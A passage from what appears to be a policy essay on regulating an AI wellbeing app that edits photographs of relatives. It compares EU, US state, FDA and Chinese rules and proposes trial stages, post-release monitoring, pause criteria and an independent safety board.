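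Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Licensed therapists may use AI for administration and support, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make treatment decisions or detect emotions. The law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so Ruth's developer could offer the app in Illinois as a way to relax but not as treatment for trauma. A therapist who speaks through a deepfake probably faces less legal risk than one who uses a therapy chatbot, because the therapist chooses the deepfake's words.

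Other states are considering limits on AI therapy, so a developer should check the rules in each state before release.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

China regulates emotional dependence more directly. Five government bodies published rules on human-like AI services in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reports that the rules cover sustained emotional interaction that imitates human personality, thinking and communication. This interaction can take place through text, images, audio or video, but the rules exclude task-oriented tools such as customer service (Xinhua, 2026).

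Companies must detect emotional distress, step in during a crisis, limit excessive use and give users full control of their personal data. These rules probably don't cover Ruth's app, because it doesn't imitate a person, but they would almost certainly cover an animated likeness of a dead parent that talks every evening.

A drawback of the duty to detect distress is that the company has to monitor users' emotions to meet it. If it does so by analysing faces or voices, the feature would count as high-risk emotion recognition in the EU. A company that operates in both places could look for signs of distress in users' words instead, but it would miss people who hide their distress.

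### What the rules require, and what they miss

| Rules | Disclosure | Dependence | Crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Tell people about AI they interact with, unless it is obvious, and about emotion recognition | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| FDA policy on wellness apps | None | None | None |
| California's SB 243 | Say that a chatbot is AI if users could be misled | Break reminders for known minors | Prevention procedure and referral |
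| Illinois's AI therapy law | Therapists need written consent to use AI on recorded sessions | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Separate rules require labels on generated content | Limit excessive use | Detect distress and step in |

The duties on dependence and crises apply mainly to conversational software. The operator of a picture app could have users who open it 20 times a night and still have no duty to them under the California or Chinese rules.

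Labelling rules leave a smaller gap. The EU requires companies to mark generated pictures so that software can recognise them. VdA notes that the Omnibus postponed this duty to 2 December 2026. The mark can be invisible, and companies don't have to mark standard editing or edits that don't substantially alter the picture. The Act also requires visible disclosure of deepfakes, but not by people who make them for private purposes. Ruth could therefore have an edited photograph on her phone with no visible label.

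None of these laws requires the maker of a wellbeing app to keep the original photograph, prove that the app's pictures help, or check what users remember later, so a reviewer who asks only whether Ruth's app is legal could approve it with almost no evidence.

### The case for release under monitoring

The FDA's TEMPO pilot already lets companies offer some mental health devices before authorisation if a clinician supervises the patients and the device poses no potential for serious risk. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* says that the agency may ask companies for safety data, a plan for collecting results, and regular reports on harm, for example every six months. The FDA expects the companies to apply for authorisation later.

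One participant, Limbic, offers 20-minute cognitive behavioural therapy sessions by phone with an AI voice. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. The service still appears to conflict with Illinois's ban on therapeutic communication by AI.

Supporters of early release can make three good arguments. People in distress already use general chatbots, so keeping a more carefully designed product off the market may leave them with a worse one. Rare harms show up only among thousands of users, far more than most trials include. And developers replace their models so often that a long trial may test software nobody uses any more.

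### The case for waiting for long trials

Monitoring can count complaints and crises, but without a comparison group it can't show whether an app is slowly making people worse. According to the FDA's summary, people in behavioural health studies often improve on a placebo, so researchers usually compare a device with a convincing sham. Yet the agency's list of useful information for TEMPO applicants includes performance goals and a statistical plan but no comparison group. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) acknowledges that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work.

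Early release also affects consent. Companies in the pilot may ask the FDA not to enforce its usual research rules on informed consent and ethics boards. According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, care providers must still get enhanced consent from patients, but that isn't the same as an independent board reviewing the plan.

The FDA's outside advisers favoured stronger evidence for products that work without a clinician. They called for high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period, and doubted that a waiting list was a suitable comparison (FDA, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025).

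For Ruth's app, the case for waiting is stronger. The main argument for early release is that people would otherwise go without help, but the developer can give everyone the spoken exercise now, which accounted for about half of the benefit in the Pinzuti experiment. The wellbeing trial described earlier follows each person for about five months, which is a short wait for the rest of the benefit. The developer should therefore release the speaking-only version and offer generated pictures only to people in the trial until the results are in.

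Frequent model updates are a weaker objection than they seem. The FDA lets device makers submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which states in advance which updates they may make and how they will test them. Ruth's developer could voluntarily do the same. Faster processing would need only a technical check, while stronger edits or a new emotional target would need a new trial.

### Conditions for each stage

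| | First trial | Public release | Use with patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the pictures | 80 adults who are not in crisis, half of them assigned to speaking only | Adults | Adults with a specific diagnosis, under a clinician's care |
| Evidence needed first | The image audit finds no fault serious enough to block release | Better wellbeing than with speaking alone or an unrelated picture, and no lasting loss of unaided coping | An independent trial in people with that diagnosis, against a convincing sham |
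| Safeguards | The consent procedure, masked faces and a person on call | The same limits, a crisis button and a way for depicted people to object | A clinical assessment and an agreed plan in case symptoms get worse |
| Who approves it | An independent ethics committee | Reviewers with no stake in sales | The medical device regulator, then the clinician and patient |

The developer should not begin with children. A picture that comforts a 16-year-old may confuse a 7-year-old, and the FDA's advisers wanted separate designs for each age group and large trials run by specialists.

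An app could pass the first trial because its pictures improve momentary ratings, then fail at the next stage because they don't improve wellbeing. The developer could still honestly sell the pictures as entertainment, but it would be hard to justify altering photographs of injured relatives for that purpose.

### What to monitor after release

The most useful safeguard is a permanent comparison group. The developer could ask new users whether they would accept random assignment to the full app or the speaking-only version for their first three months. If one in ten of those who agree gets the speaking-only version, the developer can keep checking whether the pictures help, even after updates.

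For both groups, the developer should record:

- mood on random days, measured outside the app, and unaided coping every few months;
- repeated use of the same photograph and attempts to override personal limits;
- upsetting or distorted pictures, counted separately for different groups of people shown;
- crisis referrals, and whether the person actually reached someone;
- objections from depicted people, and how long the company took to act.

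The developer should collect this information only from people who agree to it, and should also record how many stop answering.

### Findings that should pause or end use

The developer should set the limits before the trial begins, before anyone has a result to defend. If 5% of people would feel much worse the next day even without the app, that would be two people on average among the 40 who see pictures in the first trial. A reasonable rule would be to pause the trial if six or more of the 40 feel much worse the day after their first session.

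If the app does no harm, chance alone would trigger a pause about 1.4% of the time. If the app raises the share of people who feel much worse to 20%, the rule would trigger a pause about 84% of the time. The rule would miss smaller harms, so the trial also needs its comparison group. If just as many people in the speaking-only group feel worse, the pictures are probably not the cause.

The team should also pause the pictures after even one edit that makes a living person look dead, leak of users' photographs, suicide attempt that may be connected to the app, or update that bypasses the agreed limits. A pause gives the team time to find the cause and doesn't mean the app is to blame. The spoken exercise and human help should stay available unless they are part of the problem.

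The developer should permanently remove the pictures if:

- a trial large enough to detect a useful benefit finds that they do no better than speaking alone;
- wellbeing falls compared with the speaking-only group, even if users give high ratings;
- users still cope less well on their own three months after stopping;
- the software keeps harming one group of users or misrepresenting one group of depicted people, and the team can't fix it.

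If an app helps people who have a sick relative but harms people who have a problem at work, the developer could restrict it to the first use. This works only if the app can reliably tell the two apart. Any withdrawal should be gradual unless the danger is immediate.

### Who should make the decision

The developer knows the software best but loses money when the software is stopped, so someone else should also be able to stop it. A small safety board should see the results for each group and have the power to pause the pictures without the developer's permission. The board needs at least a clinician, a statistician and someone who has used such software in distress. For a small company, a university ethics committee or a board shared by several developers could do this work.

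The board's contract should let it publish its reasons, and restarting should require its agreement. Otherwise, a company could wait a week and switch the pictures back on. Regulators can halt the use of medical devices and of systems that break the AI Act, but for a wellness app like Ruth's, that contract may be the only outside check.

Ruth can stop using the app at any time without giving a reason, and her brother can have his likeness removed. Neither can judge from a few evenings whether the app is safe for everyone else. If the board can't agree whether a serious harm is real, it should keep the pictures off while it investigates, since users can still do the spoken exercise.
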